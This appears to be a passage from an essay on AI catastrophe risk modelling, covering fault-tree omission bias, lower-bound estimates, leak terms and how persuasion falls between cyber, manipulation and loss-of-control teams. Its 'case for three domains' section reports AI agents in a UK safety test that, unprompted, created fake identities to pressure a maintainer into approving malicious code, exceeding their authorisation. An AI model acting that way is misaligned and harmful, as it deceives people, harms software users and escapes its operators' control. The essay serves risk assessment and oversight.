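Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, which seems a little harsh. When the same three branches were missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of those branches' share to "other", while the students moved only 16%. But the groups of mechanics were very small, and even the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

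The "share needed" tests consistency rather than accuracy, because it comes from what similar people said about the full tree. The students could have been wrong about cars in both conditions. They attributed 26% of failures to the battery, while the mechanics attributed 41%. Nobody could test accuracy for catastrophes, because nobody knows the true shares.

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43% among students who saw the first shortened tree. If experts reacted the same way to a cyber model without persuasion, they would attribute too many break-ins to software flaws. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged the car less likely to fail to start, so an omission can lower the estimated total risk as well as distort the shares.

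Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people consider it more important. If a modeller tries to correct for years of neglecting persuasion by drawing separate branches for phishing, impersonation and recruitment, persuasion might therefore look more important than it is.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people miss so much. People might fail to think of causes that the tree doesn't show them (availability). They might think of a cause but file it under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity). Or they might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). They found support for availability and, where the categories were unclear, for ambiguity. They could not trace any of the effect to credibility, although people did have clear expectations of what a credible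 tree looks like.

If availability is the main cause, telling experts to be sceptical of a model probably won't help much, and someone has to show them the missing route. Ambiguity is a particular problem for persuasion, because an expert who thinks of a stolen password could classify it as a "technical route" even if the attacker got it by deceiving someone.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. In another experiment in the paper, people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "other" than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and the participants apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. This happened mainly to people who knew relatively little about the subject.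 A modeller who asks a non-specialist for ten ways round a laboratory's security may therefore get a longer list, but a lower estimate for the unlisted ways, than one who asks for three.

Engineers have made similar omissions with real systems. Slovic and colleagues list several kinds, and two apply to persuasion. Engineers may fail to consider how human error affects a technical system, as at Three Mile Island, where operators repeatedly misdiagnosed what the reactor was doing. They may also miss a shared cause of several failures. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. Persuasion is a shared cause that works through human error, so a modeller could overlook it for either reason.

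### Why many current models are lower bounds

A model assigns zero probability to every pathway it leaves out. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore work as lower bounds on risk. AI could contribute to so many different disasters that every modeller has to select a few scenarios, and no objective test shows whether they have selected enough. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attacks. Coverage is harder to judge for loss of control, which has no historical cases to compare against.

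A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a regulator's limit for the expected number of catastrophes were 0.10. If a model covering only some of the pathways gave 0.11, the regulator could act on it. If the model gave 0.09, the omitted pathways might add enough to exceed the limit. A lower bound is more useful for comparing interventions.

Even comparisons between interventions can be wrong if the model omits an alternative to a pathway it includes. The cyber team's 0.050 is a true lower bound on the risk of a cyberattack, but by relying on it the team overstated the benefit of better software by nearly a factor of two.

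A model that omits pathways gives a lower bound only if its other estimates aren't too high. The biology team's 0.020 is an upper bound, so adding it to the cyber team's lower bound gives a total that is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that leaving out the interactions between capabilities, attackers and defences can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates.

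An assessment can omit a pathway because nobody thought of it or because nobody was assigned to assess it. Wisakanto and colleagues classify risks by whether assessors are aware of them and whether they understand them. Their "unknown knowns" are latent risks that come from blind spots in the assessment methods and often surface only after release. A persuasion step that falls between two teams' assignments fits this description well. Security specialists, for example, have understood phishing for decades, so they can include it in a cyber model without discovering anything new.

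### A case for three domains

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations without authorisation. The institute had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. It counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can inspect and propose changes to. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. Alspach (2026) emphasises in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. Khaleej Times (2026) reports in *UK's AI safety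 test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* that the institute found no resulting harm.

A cyber team could treat this case as an attack on software that other people rely on, a manipulation team as an attempt to deceive someone into a decision, and a loss-of-control team as an agent going beyond what its operators had authorised. Journalists were divided in much the same way. The headline of ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) described it as a cyberattack, while Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presented it as part of a growing problem of control. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the institute linked the case to autonomy and deception, although it had set out to test cyber skills.

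All three teams could also leave the appeal to the maintainer for someone else to assess. A cyber test may score only whether an agent solves the technical problem. A manipulation team that focuses on campaigns to change public opinion, as OpenAI's governance framework does, would have little reason to study an appeal to one programmer. A loss-of-control team might concentrate on whether an agent can evade its monitors and leave out the appeal because the maintainer was not a monitor.

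Under the bookkeeping rule suggested earlier, any damage from the code would count as harm from a cyberattack, but somebody still has to test how often a maintainer would approve such code. In this case, a person's decision stopped it. A team that checked only whether the malicious code worked would have made the biology team's mistake of taking the approval for granted.

A modeller should be careful about taking numbers from the case. Ten of the 122 runs (8%) included an unsanctioned action, but that share doesn't measure how often persuasion succeeds. It also averages over very different models. Seventeen of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, so the rate for the public versions could be much lower.

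The case is better evidence about whether a system will try to deceive people without being told to. In the invented model, this tendency belongs to l, not M, because l covers everything required for a loss of control except access.

### What to look for in a system card

The best public evidence of whether anyone assessed a persuasion step is usually the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and how the company tested it. But a modeller can't rely on the headings, because a test of social engineering might appear under cybersecurity, manipulation or autonomy. OpenAI has no tracked category for persuasion, so in its cards it makes sense to check cybersecurity and anything on long-range autonomy. In Google's cards, it makes sense to check both harmful manipulation and cybersecurity.

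What matters most is whether the test included a person to persuade, or at least someone or something playing that person.

| Test reported in the card | What a modeller can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The model has to get past a person to break into a network | How often persuasion works as a step in an attack |
| The model tries to change people's opinions or small choices | Something about standalone manipulation, but little about help desks or laboratories |
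| The model solves hacking problems with no people in them | The strength of the technical route only |
| Testers ask the model to write fraudulent messages and count refusals | How well one safeguard works, but not how persuasive the messages would be |
| No test of persuasion | Nothing, since the developer may have run a test and not published it |

The last row is the easiest to misread. If a card doesn't mention social engineering, the modeller should keep the previous estimate of M and its full range rather than set M to zero.

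A useful card would also state what the model had to persuade someone to do, what the baseline was, and whether the tested version refused requests as often as the public one. The modeller should check whether the developer used the result elsewhere in the card. If the manipulation section reports a large improvement in persuasion but the cyber section doesn't mention it, the developer has tested the capability but hasn't assessed persuasion as a step in a cyberattack.

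### A review across domains

Someone who is responsible for the whole model, and not just one hazard, could look for these gaps in five steps:

1. List every human decision in each pathway, including decisions not to act, such as failing to report a strange call.
2. Write down who tests each decision, and with what evidence.
3. Run joint scenarios for pathways that need skills from more than one domain.
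4. Add a leak term for routes that nobody has listed.
5. Add up each shared capability's contributions across all the domains.

For the invented model, the first two steps might produce a table like this:

| Human decision | Role in the model | Natural team | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A help-desk worker resets a password | One of two routes | Cyber | Tests contain only software |
| A laboratory employee agrees to help | Required | Unclear | Biologists test laboratory knowledge and assume that recruitment succeeds |
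| An engineer gives the system more access | One of two routes | Loss of control | Tests cover evading monitors but not persuading people |
| Many people believe a false claim | Not in the model | Manipulation | Nobody has agreed how to measure the harm |

The table should name a person or team for every row, even if the evidence column is empty. Writing "everyone considers persuasion" is not enough, because the cyber and biology teams could both say that and still make the mistakes described above.

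A joint scenario tests whether two routes combine as the model assumes. The cyber team could build an isolated copy of a company's network, and the manipulation team could recruit volunteers to play its staff. They would test an AI system with only the technical route open, with only persuasion allowed, and with both. If the system got in 50% of the time by the technical route and 30% by persuasion, it should get in 65% of the time with both if the routes are independent. A rate near 50% would suggest that failed attempts at persuasion put the staff on guard. A rate well above 65% would suggest that each route makes the other more effective, perhaps because a message from a hacked account is more convincing. With 100 runs, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, small enough to distinguish 65% from 50% but not from 60%.

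The loss-of-control team could use the same exercise to see whether the system tries to persuade people when no one has told it to. After the August case, the organisers would need to be sure that the system couldn't reach anyone outside the exercise.

#### Adding a leak term

In the cyberattack, the leak term could be a third route under the OR gate, called "any other way in". If the leak is 0.2, then:

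P(cyberattack) = 0.10 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.072

The total rises from 0.065 to 0.072, but persuasion's contribution falls from 0.015 to 0.012, because an attacker who fails at persuasion now has two other ways to get in. In the biological attack, the attackers might bribe or threaten someone, or already have a member who works in a laboratory. If these alternatives work 5% of the time, the probability of the attack becomes 0.02 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.0067. Persuasion's removal share falls from 100% to 85%, because the attack is now possible without it.

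The 1978 experiments are a good reason to distrust anyone's first guess at a leak. The correct share for "other" was about twice what the mechanics gave and about three times what the students gave. Nobody knows whether experts on cyberattacks would err by a similar amount, so a modeller shouldn't apply these ratios as a correction, but could use them as a rough test. If the experts put the leak for the cyberattack at 0.1, the modeller could also try 0.2 and 0.3, which would raise the probability from 0.0685 to 0.072 and 0.0755. A decision that changed within that range would be fragile.

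Asking the experts for wider ranges is no substitute. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure contain the true value, it falls outside those ranges 20% to 50% of the time.

Records are a better check where they exist. About one in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled, according to Slovic and colleagues. If an engineer listed the possible causes of failure for an ordinary new dam and their probabilities added up to one in 1,000, the list would apparently be missing causes with a combined probability of about 0.0023, which is most of the risk. A modeller could make the same comparison for a common type of cyberattack, but there are no comparable records for biological attacks or loss of control.

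The main objection to a leak term is that it doesn't specify any causes, so it doesn't help anyone choose which defence to build, and a modeller could adjust it until the total looked right. Modellers should therefore report the total with and without the leak, and reduce the leak whenever they move a route from it into the tree. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend a similar allowance, an ample buffer in the assessed risk for unknown unknowns. But if a regulator has already lowered its limit to allow for unlisted causes, including a full leak term in the estimate would count them twice.

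#### Adding up the contributions

In the invented model, persuasion's contributions of 0.015, 0.006 and 0.009 add up to 0.030 expected catastrophes. They can be added because each measures how much one hazard's probability would fall if persuasion never worked. Persuasion's contribution should not be added to the technical route's, because some attacks are prevented only if both persuasion and the technical route fail.

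If the hazards differ greatly in severity, adding expected harm makes more sense. If the cyberattack would kill 50 people, the loss of control 1,000 and the biological attack 10,000 (again, invented figures), removing persuasion would prevent about 70 expected deaths. Of these, 60 would be from the biological attack, even though persuasion adds the least to its probability. The reviewer should also add any standalone manipulation risk. Somebody with the authority to delay a release should decide in advance how large a total is acceptable.

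### Where the review can stop

A sceptic might object that such a review has no natural limit, because almost every step in a catastrophe involves a human decision somewhere. Planning, writing software and finding information also contribute to several hazards, as persuasion does. With five such capabilities and four domains, reviewers would have 20 combinations to examine before considering how the capabilities affect each other. The sceptic could also cite Jackson and colleagues' workshop, where participants worried that risk modelling already has too few resources to keep up.

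The objection is correct that a review is never complete. But this is equally true within a single domain, and cyber teams still publish useful models of a few attacks. Reviewers need a rule for deciding when more work on a step isn't worthwhile.

One such rule is to give the untested step its most extreme value and see whether the decision changes. If persuasion always worked, the probability of a cyberattack in the invented model would be 0.10. If the limit were 0.12, no test of persuasion could change the decision about cyberattacks, and the cyber team could stop. The expected number of catastrophes across all three hazards would be 0.16, so with an overall limit of 0.20 the whole review could stop.

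Reviewers can also leave a decision to one domain's team if it appears in only one pathway and doesn't depend on a shared capability. Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of building risk models from reusable parts, which would save more work. One team could maintain the persuasion component, with a separate success rate for each kind of target, and the other teams could use it without repeating the research. Jackson and colleagues also discuss checking only the parts of a risk model that have changed. If a new AI system were better at persuasion but no better at biology, reviewers would need to update the values for M and recalculate the total, but they wouldn't need to review laboratory skills again.

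These rules limit the work on pathways already in the model. They don't help reviewers decide when to stop searching for new ones, because an extreme value can only be assigned to a step that is in the model. Reviewers have to set a budget for that search before they start, and a larger leak term is appropriate if the budget is small.
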